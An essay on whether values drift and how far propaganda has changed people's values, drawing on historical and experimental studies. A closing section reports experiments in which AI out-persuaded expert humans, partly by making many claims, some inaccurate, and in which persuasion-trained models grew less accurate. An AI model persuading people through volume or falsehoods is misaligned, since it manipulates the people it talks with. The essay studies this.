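The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, and slavery in most of its colonies under an act of 1833, because the sugar islands were in decline and the new industrialists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher countered in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing and profitable when Parliament acted against it. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International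 Moral Action* (1999) that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years.

In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown points out that many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. He thinks the American Revolution changed this. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after losing the war, Britons had a reason to show they were the more virtuous nation. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, the campaign against slavery might have started much later or faced a far stronger bloc of slaveholders. Brown therefore thinks British abolitionism could easily not have happened.

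The historian Ian Morris disagrees in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), arguing that the amount of energy a society can capture largely settles which values work for it. Farming societies relied on forced labour because few free people would work for what landowners could afford to pay. Coal and oil raised productivity and wages until employers could attract the workers they needed, and slavery lost its use. The timing fits well, since slavery had lasted for thousands of years and nearly every country abolished it within two centuries of the steam engine.

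The end of slavery may not have been inevitable. Industrial economies can use forced labour. In 1944 Germany had more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war at work, most of them under compulsion. Abolition can also be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after a mass revolt in what is now Haiti, but Napoleon restored it in 1802 and it lasted until 1848. Countries also influenced each other's decisions. Britain used treaties and its navy to press other states to give up the slave trade, so near-universal abolition is weaker evidence that abolition was inevitable than it would be if each country had decided independently. Industrial growth probably made abolition much easier, but when it came, and perhaps whether it came at all, seems to have depended on politics.

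The campaign is also awkward for Hanson, because argument visibly contributed to it. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament against the slave trade, after campaigners had spent years publishing testimony and diagrams of slave ships. But Quakers in Pennsylvania had made many of the same arguments in 1688, and for most of a century those arguments persuaded few people outside Quaker circles.

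### The children's houses

A parent's attachment to a child is a better test of how far culture can go than slavery, which concerns strangers and rivals, about whom humans may have no strong inborn preference. The founders of the kibbutzim, collective farms that Jewish settlers set up in Palestine from 1910 onwards, tried to loosen that attachment. They wanted to free women from housework and raise people whose first loyalty was to the group. On most kibbutzim, children lived from infancy in a children's house with others of their age. Trained caregivers looked after them by day, and one or two watchwomen listened for crying at night, often over an intercom. Parents usually spent a few hours with their children in the late afternoon.

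Infants who slept in kibbutz children's houses still became attached to their parents, but less securely. In *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (1994), Abraham Sagi, Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues compared 23 of these infants with 25 who spent their days in similar group care but slept at home. They observed each infant as its mother left the room and came back, and classed it as securely attached if her return comforted it and it soon went back to playing. Of the infants who slept at home, 80 percent were securely attached, compared with 48 percent of those who slept communally. Since the two groups had similar days, the nights apart are the most likely cause. However, the sample was small, and the families were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of kibbutz.

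Parents' feelings proved hard to change as well. The anthropologist Melford Spiro studied one kibbutz in 1951 and expected its way of raising children to give them new attitudes to the family. When he returned in 1975, women who had grown up in the children's houses wanted more time with their own children. In *Gender and Culture* (1979), he concluded that motives that precede any culture had resurfaced. By the end of the 1990s, children in nearly every kibbutz slept at home with their parents.

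There are other explanations. Most kibbutz women had ended up working in the kitchens, laundries and nurseries, so they may have found family life more satisfying than their jobs. As the kibbutzim grew richer, they could afford homes with room for children, and the surrounding Israeli society was strongly family-centred. Nobody can separate these causes in a single historical case. Still, this was an attempt over two or three generations by people who believed in it, and it is some of the best evidence for a pull back towards a particular value. Members acted on that pull through ordinary meetings and votes. Mothers who disliked the arrangement could say so or leave, and a state that allowed neither might have kept the children's houses open much longer.

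### How much of the change came from technology?

Ben Garfinkel thinks Hanson overstates the effect of drift. He suggests that the difference between the average society of 10,000 BC and that of AD 1000 would have been less than half as large if technology and the economy had stood still. He traces the spread of inequality and slavery largely to farming, which gave an advantage to societies organised in certain ways. Over a long enough time, those were the societies that survived.

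The plough seems to have shaped values about men and women that parents kept passing on long after the tool had stopped mattering. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working a field with a hoe, so men did most of the fieldwork in societies that adopted the plough. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013) that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs hold less egalitarian views about men and women today, and that fewer of the women work outside the home. The pattern appears even among the children of immigrants, who grew up under the same laws and in the same economy as their neighbours.

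Culture also produces large differences that owe little to technology. In a discussion with Garfinkel, another participant pointed out that vegetarianism has for centuries been far more common in India than in southern China, where the climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel called this a good example and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for over a thousand years. He thinks such differences matter a great deal, but that technology has larger effects over longer periods.

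Garfinkel and Hanson disagree less than it seems, since both think cultural change keeps pace with the economy. No society expects its technology to stay fixed, but if one's did and Garfinkel is right, its values would change less than the historical record suggests, because much of the recorded change followed from new ways of making a living.

### Fewer cultures and weaker selection

Hanson has since come to think that cultural drift is a greater danger now than it was in the past. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he defines it as the cultural change that remains after excluding inherited responses to circumstances and the replacement of less successful cultures by more successful ones. This differs slightly from value drift because he is concerned with whether a change helps a culture survive, not whether its members would endorse it.

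Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent, slow-changing peasant cultures. Many drifted into harmful customs, but war, famine or disease soon destroyed those cultures, and their neighbours took over the land. Nations have since absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single culture shared by the world's elites is now absorbing the national ones. Cultures now rarely die, and activists win admiration for changing deep norms. The world economy also doubles in less than twenty years, so a norm that worked for one generation may not suit the next.

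The effect of having fewer cultures is easy to calculate. Suppose random shocks typically carry one culture's average on some value 1 standard deviation from where it began in a century. If the world has N cultures of equal size that drift independently, the world average typically moves by 1/√N:

| Independent cultures | Typical movement of the world average in a century |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003 standard deviations |
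| 200 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 |

When there are many cultures, their drifts in values mostly cancel out and almost any value that some people lose survives somewhere else, whereas in a single world culture everyone's values drift together. This argument assumes that shocks are equally large whatever a culture's size, but a world culture of billions might be harder to shift than a village's. Hanson would reply that a small elite sets a world culture's fashions.

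He supports the argument by comparing civilisations to companies. Company cultures, he says, change quickly and usually for the worse, even though managers can dismiss people and stand to make a lot of money by stopping the decline. Industries improve mainly because better firms replace worse ones. He doubts that anyone can steer the culture of a whole civilisation if managers with these powers usually fail to steer a company's.

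Hanson predicts that population and innovation will fall, and that small religious groups with many children will come to dominate the world. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, and if they doubled every twenty years for three centuries, there would be 13 billion of them. But the forecast requires that few Amish children leave over that time and that no liberal branches split off. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic essay, calls the predicted collapse of innovation the weakest part of the case. It quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two scholars of cultural evolution, who think that schools and research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size.

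Another critic asks, in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, why it is a problem for a fitter culture to replace another, since cultural evolution is supposed to work that way. Hanson replied in the comments that a very different successor would discard things people value about their culture. That is a reason to worry about losing particular values, and being fitter does not make a culture better.

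The thesis also gives human nature a larger role than Hanson's earlier argument did. Some of the drift, he says, is predictable. Farming cultures held people to hard work, self-control and religion, and as selection weakens, people return to more forager-like habits, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity. One would expect this if human biology had favored those habits all along and farming cultures had suppressed them.

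### Whether drifting values come back

A reader of Hanson's 2018 post pointed out that the number of values matters, because swings between left and right tend to reverse while a random walk through many dimensions almost never returns to its starting point. The mathematician George Pólya proved the exact version of this in 1921. A random walk along a line or a street grid is certain to return eventually, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance of ever returning is only 34 percent, and in eight dimensions it is about 7 percent.

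Pólya's random walks include no pull towards the starting point. Adding one limits how far a society typically drifts, but it rarely keeps all of the society's values near their resting points at once. If ten values drift independently, each with a pull that keeps its long-run spread at 0.5 standard deviations, the society's typical distance from its resting point settles at 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6. The chance that all ten values are within 0.5 of their resting points at any given moment is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2 percent. So even if biology pulled on every value, a society would nearly always be some way from its resting point on several of them. If a value has no pull, as may be true of attitudes to distant strangers, nothing limits how far it can drift.

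### Which future values are realistic?

If the range of possible values is this wide, people preparing for the future need a way to decide which changes to take seriously. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism* (2021), proposes a systematic study of future values. He describes a moral outlook as specifying what is good and bad, who counts morally, which goods take priority, and how they should be distributed, for instance whether to maximise the total or make sure that everyone has enough. Varying these elements produces many possible outlooks, most of them of no interest. Danaher gives the example of a society that recognises only one good, the pleasure of scratching one's knees. He excludes such cases by drawing on history, psychology, and a fairly stable list of things that people have considered good, such as friendship, knowledge, beauty and health.

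Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, objects that the list is less stable than it seems. Sustainability became widely valued only in the late twentieth century. Chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West, and being born outside marriage was once a disgrace in England but now hardly matters there. Hopster suggests asking instead whether a change is realistic given the present state of the world. Existing knowledge must not rule the change out, and there must be some positive reason to think it could happen, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. The society of knee-scratchers fails this test because nobody can point to a mechanism or a precedent for it.

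He also advises planners to start with the changes that would do the most harm and then ask whether they are realistic, without estimating exactly how likely they are. The possible collapse of the Atlantic current that warms Europe is a similar case. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered a collapse this century very unlikely, but it would do so much damage that governments have reason to prepare for it.

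Hopster counts a future change in values as realistic if it has either a precedent or a mechanism that could produce it. A return of legal slavery qualifies because it has many precedents, including France, where the government restored slavery after abolishing it. A society in which parents feel nothing for their own children has no clear precedent. Perhaps the nearest thing to a trial was communal child-rearing on kibbutzim, which later moved children back into their parents' homes. But a reliable way of altering parental feeling in the brain would make such a society realistic even without a precedent.

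## What have propaganda and indoctrination done to people's values?

Several governments have used their control of schools and broadcasting to try to change what a whole generation cares about. Unlike the founders of the kibbutzim, who had to persuade parents to let their children sleep elsewhere, these governments didn't need parents' agreement. It is hard to tell how far they succeeded, because such governments usually change wages, laws and policing at the same time. The best studies therefore compare similar people whose exposure to propaganda differed by chance, for example because of the year they were born, the date their province changed its textbooks, or a hill that blocked a radio signal.

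### Children who grew up under Nazism

The Nazi government taught racial hatred throughout the school curriculum and made young people join the Hitler Youth, where racial ideology filled 45 of the 105 pages in the official training handbook. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) studied what remained half a century later, using surveys of 5,300 people from 1996 and 2006. The surveys asked seven questions about Jews, including whether they had too much influence in the world and how the respondent would feel about a Jewish neighbour. Voigtländer and Voth classed people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions.

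About 10 percent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, more than double the share among those born in the decade before or after. With education and other characteristics held constant, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher in the 1930s cohort than among everyone else, 3.6 percent of whom met the definition. The cohort's average answer to all seven questions was also more hostile, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so the difference was not limited to fanatics.

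People born in the 1920s spent more of their youth under Nazism, and their average views were more hostile. Yet the men among them were no more likely than other Germans to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the keenest young Nazis had died in the war. Many of them had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had especially heavy losses, and fewer men of that age survived in towns with a record of anti-Semitic violence.

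The study has no comparison group of Germans who were the same age but went to different schools. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger, and many lost their fathers, so hardship rather than schooling could have embittered them. But the effect was larger in districts where openly anti-Semitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that in districts where those parties had won no votes, the share of committed anti-Semites was 4.3 percentage points higher in the 1930s cohort than in other cohorts. In districts where the parties had won 10 percent, it was 8.3 points higher. Wartime hardship would not obviously produce this pattern, but lessons that agreed with what children already heard at home might.

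The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town made no difference to the effect. Voigtländer and Voth conclude by elimination that schools and youth organisations caused most of it. They could not compare children with and without Nazi schooling, because every German child had it.

### China's new politics textbook

A change of textbook in China allowed a cleaner test. Between 2004 and 2010, nearly every Chinese province introduced a new high school politics course that the government had designed to shape students' views. Provinces switched in different years, and students who had started school a year too early kept the old books until they graduated. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and estimated the effect of the course roughly as follows:

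effect = (new cohort − old cohort, where the books changed) − (the same two cohorts' difference, where they did not)

The first bracket removes lasting differences between provinces. Subtracting the second removes any change that was happening to young people all over China.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common, saw China as more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and unrestrained democracy. The effects were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to between the 54th and 58th percentile. They also appeared among students who had not just left school, though no one in the sample had left more than four years earlier.

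The government also wanted students to care more about the environment and to feel part of a Chinese nation that included all its ethnic groups. Students came to feel slightly more part of this nation and to care slightly less about the environment, but neither change was statistically significant.

These two aims were the closest to values in the strict sense. Questions such as how many officials take bribes and how democratic China is are largely factual, and the new books contained many new facts. The word "election" appears 120 times in the new books and twice in the old ones. A student who learned that villagers elect their village heads could reasonably conclude that China was more democratic than she had thought, without any change in what she wanted. Scepticism about markets may come closer to a change in values, and the same students bought fewer stocks and bonds. But the survey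 had only one question about markets, and the effect was not significant among students who had specialised in science.

Students may also have simply given the answers they thought the government wanted. Cantoni and colleagues doubt this, partly because the new textbooks did not raise trust in banks, charities or people in general. That rules out a general tendency to claim more trust, but students could still have learned from the textbooks which answers about officials were safe.

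### Radio and television

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic government controlled political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where access was better. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and within weeks German radio broadcasts had switched to supporting the Nazis. By the election in March, radio was winning them votes. Listeners' values are unlikely to have reversed so quickly, so their votes probably followed the news they were hearing.

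Once the Nazis were in power, their radio broadcasts increased denunciations and other hostile acts against Jews where anti-Semitism had long been common, but reduced them where it had been rare. Nazi schooling seems to have been harder to resist, since Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply some effect on children even in districts where anti-Semitic parties had won no votes. But they count a district as having no such votes even if no anti-Semitic candidate stood there, so some of these districts may have been more prejudiced than they appear.

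In Rwanda in 1994, the radio station RTLM called on the Hutu majority to exterminate the Tutsi minority, and at least 500,000 Tutsis died in about three months. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated the station's effect by using the country's hills, which block radio signals and leave some villages without reception for reasons unrelated to politics. He measured participation in the genocide by the number of people later prosecuted in each village. An increase of one standard deviation in RTLM coverage was associated with 12 to 13 percent more participation. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, a tenth of the total, to the station. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

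Much of RTLM's influence was indirect. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that it added 6,000 militia members in the villages that could hear it and another 16,000 through contact with neighbouring villages. This fits what perpetrators told interviewers, that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, thinks the station emboldened local leaders and set off some attacks, but only because violence was already spreading. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* calls this plausible and notes that Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot disprove it. He compared villages that were all in the middle of the same genocide, so his estimate doesn't show what the broadcasts would have done in peacetime. He also measured who could receive the signal, but many people in range may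 have had no radio or not listened.

Even if the estimate is right, the killers' values may not have changed. RTLM made it clear that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property, so a man who already wanted his neighbour's land learned that he could take it. The station may also have shown each listener that others were ready to join in. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012), an earlier version of the study, includes a model in which broadcasts increase violence by helping people coordinate.

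An experiment after the genocide suggests that radio can change behaviour in this way. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had some Rwandan communities listen for a year to a soap opera about reconciliation, while others listened to one about health. She reported in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009) that the reconciliation programme hardly altered listeners' own beliefs. But listeners did change their view of what other people considered acceptable, and they behaved more cooperatively. Such a change can disappear quickly if people think that everyone else has changed back.

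Television can also change how people live when nobody is running a campaign. In Brazil, one network, Rede Globo, made nearly all the popular soap operas. Among their leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea compared areas that the network's signal reached in different years. They found that the signal's arrival reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 5 percent, with the largest effect on poorer women. Parents in areas with the signal were also more likely to name their children after soap opera characters.

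Having fewer children changes a person's life far more than giving a different answer in a survey. Some women may have come to care more about comfort, freedom or a career, but others may have wanted a small family all along and learned from the soap operas that it was possible and respectable.

### Forty years of communism

After the Second World War, Germany split into a communist east and a capitalist west, which reunited in 1990. East Germans could then answer surveys without the old regime punishing them for their views. In *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans' answers from 1997 and 2002 about whether the state or private individuals should provide for people who are old, ill or out of work. East Germans were much more likely to choose the state, particularly older East Germans, who had lived longest under communism.

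The gap was closing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the convergence to younger cohorts replacing older ones and two thirds to individuals changing their minds.

Attitudes towards women's work followed a different pattern. East Germany had encouraged mothers to take jobs and provided nurseries for their children. In *Political Regimes and the Family* (2012), Stefan Bauernschuster and Helmut Rainer found that East Germans were still more egalitarian than West Germans about the roles of men and women two decades after reunification, with no sign that the gap was narrowing.

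These differences may not all come from communism. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020) that even before 1945 the east had a larger working class and more of its women had jobs. About a fifth of East Germans also moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked the regime had the most reason to go. The gap between east and west in the 1990s was therefore probably larger than the effect of communist rule, though earlier differences cannot easily explain why older people leaned most strongly towards the state.

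### When persuasion fails

Much persuasion achieves very little, at least among adults who can hear the other side. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 49 field experiments in which researchers randomly chose which American voters would receive visits, calls, letters or advertisements from campaigns. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Early contact sometimes shifted voters, but the effect had usually faded by election day. Campaigns did better in primaries and referendums, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

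Hitler's speeches seem to have won few votes. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Peter Selb and Simon Munzert, 2018) found that his public appearances made almost no difference in four of the five elections before he took power. The exception was the presidential runoff of 1932, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign.

Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow proposed a common measure for such results in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence* (2010). The persuasion rate is the share of people who change their minds among those who hear a message and did not already agree with it:

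f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

Here yT and yC are the shares who hold the view in a group with more access to the message and a group with less, eT and eC are the shares of those groups who heard the message, and y₀ is the share who would hold the view without it. Suppose a station reaches 60 percent of one town and 10 percent of another, support for its cause is 2 points higher in the first town, and 40 percent would have supported the cause without the station. The persuasion rate is then 0.02 / 0.5 × 1 / 0.6, or about 7 percent.

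Cantoni and colleagues give persuasion rates of 3 to 8 percent for the American channel Fox News. For the Chinese textbooks, the median rate across their questions was 8 percent, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20 percent. Three years of compulsory lessons appear to have persuaded people somewhat more effectively than a news channel. A low rate can still matter if the message reaches everyone, or if a government repeats it for decades and people do not return to their old view between repetitions.

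### "Brainwashing" in Korea

Among attempts whose results researchers could examine, the most intense effort to convert adults took place in prison camps during the Korean War. Chinese officials tried to turn captured soldiers into supporters of communism with a version of the "thought reform" they practised on their own citizens. The American journalist Edward Hunter had popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950, and many Americans came to believe that the Chinese could remake a person's mind at will.

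The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners and described a much less mysterious procedure in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). The captors separated officers from their men and removed anyone who emerged as a leader. They held back encouraging letters and recruited informers, so that prisoners stopped trusting each other. They made the men sit through long lectures, discuss them in groups and write confessions. Those who cooperated got better food and more freedom.

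Many prisoners cooperated, for instance by signing peace petitions, but few came to believe in communism. About 4,400 Americans returned home and 21 refused to. Not all of these men were converts. Some had informed on other prisoners and feared punishment, and Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, said he wanted to escape American racism. Most of the 21 had left China by the end of the 1960s.

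In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton reached a similar conclusion about civilians. He interviewed 25 Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had gone through thought reform, mostly at universities. The prisoners had endured chains, exhaustion and cellmates who demanded confession day and night. Some were badly confused on release, and a few defended their captors. Over the next few years, most of those he followed up moved back towards their earlier outlook, though often with lasting doubts or some sympathy for what they had heard.

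These results are better evidence about prisoners who went home than about a whole society. Lifton met his Chinese subjects in Hong Kong, after they had left China, so he was unlikely to meet people who had been won over by thought reform. Schein argued in *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) that a person's new outlook lasts only if the people around them support it. The Americans returned to families and newspapers that rejected what they had heard in the camps, whereas a Chinese student went back to a university where everyone had attended the same sessions.

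### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that evolution made humans careful about what they accept from others. If listeners had generally believed whatever suited the speaker, they would have done better to stop listening, and communication would have collapsed. People therefore compare a claim with what they already think, ask for reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier says that people who are too tired or distracted to do this tend to keep their existing view, so exhausting them is a poor way to change their minds.

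On this account, mass propaganda works mostly by telling people what they are ready to hear or giving them an excuse for what they already want to do. This explains the failed campaign calls, the American prisoners, and the German towns where anti-Semitic radio backfired. It also fits the historian Ian Kershaw's findings, on which Mercier relies, that Nazi propaganda did little to make Germans accept the killing of disabled patients or admire local party bosses.

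The German children are harder for Mercier to explain. He can reply that a child has good reason to trust her teachers if she has never caught them in a lie and nobody she knows contradicts them. This is probably right, but it makes his argument much less comforting. A careful person checks sources against each other, but if a single authority controls them all, every check will confirm its falsehoods.

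People also acquire values in ways that involve no claim they could reject through vigilance. A girl who admires a glamorous character on television may start to want a similar life, and a boy who marches with his friends each week may come to love marching.

### What made propaganda work?

Being young during the indoctrination seems to have mattered most, which fits panel surveys in which young adults change more than older ones. The largest effect that lasted for decades was on Germans who were 15 or younger when the Nazi regime fell. In East Germany, however, older people held more socialist views because they had spent more years under communism, so length of exposure also matters.

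Propaganda also worked better when it built on people's existing prejudices, and it sometimes backfired when it attacked their loyalties. About a decade after the war between Croats and Serbs, some Croatian villages could pick up Serbian public radio, which was meant for Serbs and often hostile to Croats. DellaVigna and colleagues found in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014) that these villages voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists in the 2007 parliamentary election. This limits what a regime can do at first, but less so over several generations, because new propaganda can build on the prejudices that earlier propaganda left behind.

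Censorship can work even when people are able to get around it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free software that bypassed the government's internet controls. Around half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news, partly because the students didn't know how much they would value it. When the researchers also paid some students for four months to answer quizzes about foreign news, those students began reading it, kept reading it after the payments stopped, and came to trust their government less.

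Rewards and penalties produce obedience more reliably than they produce belief. They got signatures from the prisoners in Korea, and promises of impunity and loot probably helped draw killers into the Rwandan militias. But they can also keep people exposed to other influences. Chinese students had to learn the politics textbook to do well in the university entrance examination, and German children had to attend meetings of the Hitler Youth. A government that fails to persuade parents can still use penalties to make them send their children to its schools.

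### A temporary push or a new resting point?

In the simple model of drift, a push shifts a society's values only while it lasts, whereas a change in the resting point remains. The studies differ greatly in how long after the propaganda anyone looked for its effects:

| Influence | Estimated effect | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi schools and youth groups | 5.8 points more committed anti-Semites | 51 and 61 years after the regime fell |
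| New Chinese politics textbook | 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on several political views | Within four years of leaving school |
| RTLM in Rwanda | About a tenth of all participation | During the genocide |
| Brazilian soap operas | About 5 percent fewer births a year | While the network was broadcasting |
| Communism in East Germany | More support for state provision | 7 and 12 years after reunification |
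| American campaign contact | About zero on choice of candidate | Mostly by election day |
| Thought reform in Korea | 21 of about 4,400 Americans stayed | On release |

Nazi indoctrination seems to have lastingly changed the values of individual Germans born in the 1930s. After more than fifty years in a democracy, or in a communist state and then a democracy, they were still more anti-Semitic than people a little older or younger. "The striking thing is that it doesn't go away afterward," Voth said, according to The Forward's *Germans Who Grew Up in Nazi Era More Anti-Semitic*.

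The effect on German society as a whole looks more temporary. The 1930s cohort made up about 17 percent of the sample, so its extra 5.8 points raised the overall share of committed anti-Semites by only about one point, and that increase will mostly vanish as its members die. But some of it has passed to later generations. In towns where indoctrination had been most effective, Voigtländer and Voth found more anti-Semitism even among people born after 1975, and the towns' older prejudices did not fully explain it. Their earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), gives evidence that parents pass such attitudes to their children.

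East Germans' support for the welfare state faded much faster. If "almost disappear" means that nine tenths of the gap closes in 20 to 40 years, half of it closes in 6 to 12. Most of these people had been adults under communism, and they may have supported state provision because they thought it worked best, then changed their minds after trying something else.

This fading is only weak evidence that human nature pulls values back to a biological baseline. East Germans moved towards the views of West Germans, whose laws, employers and television they now shared. After 1945, the Allies removed Nazi teachers and textbooks, and later governments taught German children about the Holocaust. In both cases, influences in the opposite direction replaced the old propaganda. To measure the biological pull, researchers would need a society where propaganda stopped and nothing took its place, but no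 such case exists.

Researchers also lack a good case of propaganda that never stopped. The Nazis ruled for twelve years and the East German communists for about forty, so many of the people they governed had parents or grandparents who remembered life before the regime. North Korea has controlled its schools and news for more than seventy years, long enough that almost everyone who remembered an earlier time has died. But outsiders cannot survey its people freely, and those who escape are probably not typical of those who stay.

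## Can AI persuasion change values as well as opinions?

A chatbot can talk with each person separately and respond to their doubts, whereas a textbook or radio broadcast gives everyone the same message and cannot answer objections. Chatbots might therefore influence adults whom leaflets and lectures do not. In experiments on political issues, AI has persuaded people better than expert humans did, but it is much less clear whether AI can change what people care about.

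### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, or at Oxford University. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting any data. In three of the four, listeners rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

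The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best could win £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in listeners' agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
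|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human was reliably more persuasive than the AI's average, so the AI's advantage was not due to a few weak human persuaders. Of the listeners who initially opposed a statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

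The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to an AI or a canvasser about Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

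### Why coached debaters could only tie

After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved too little to rule out chance.

The AI lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human speed and message length, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. The limits also reduced the AI's factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences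 in persuasiveness.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade listeners. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and listeners who heard more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

Earlier experiments pointed to the same mechanism. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about 707 issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Models told to give facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average, despite widespread fears about personalised propaganda. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points.

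Training a model specifically to persuade could matter more. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift the listener most, then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial system. It also slightly lowered the share of accurate claims in the two freely available models tested, one small and one large. Other changes that made models more persuasive usually lowered accuracy too. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

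### Most of the effect fades

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 team resurveyed 2,782 listeners in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. When listeners to the charity appeals received another £1 after four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the listeners donated.

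Some factual beliefs change more durably. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand report an experiment in which people discussed with GPT-4 a conspiracy theory they believed, and it answered the evidence they gave. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. The change may have lasted because people who lose their reasons for a belief have no reason to return to it.

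None of these results requires a change in values, since new facts alone can change an opinion. The AI that raised money for Save the Children had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so its listeners may have learned that their money would do more good than they had thought, without becoming more generous.

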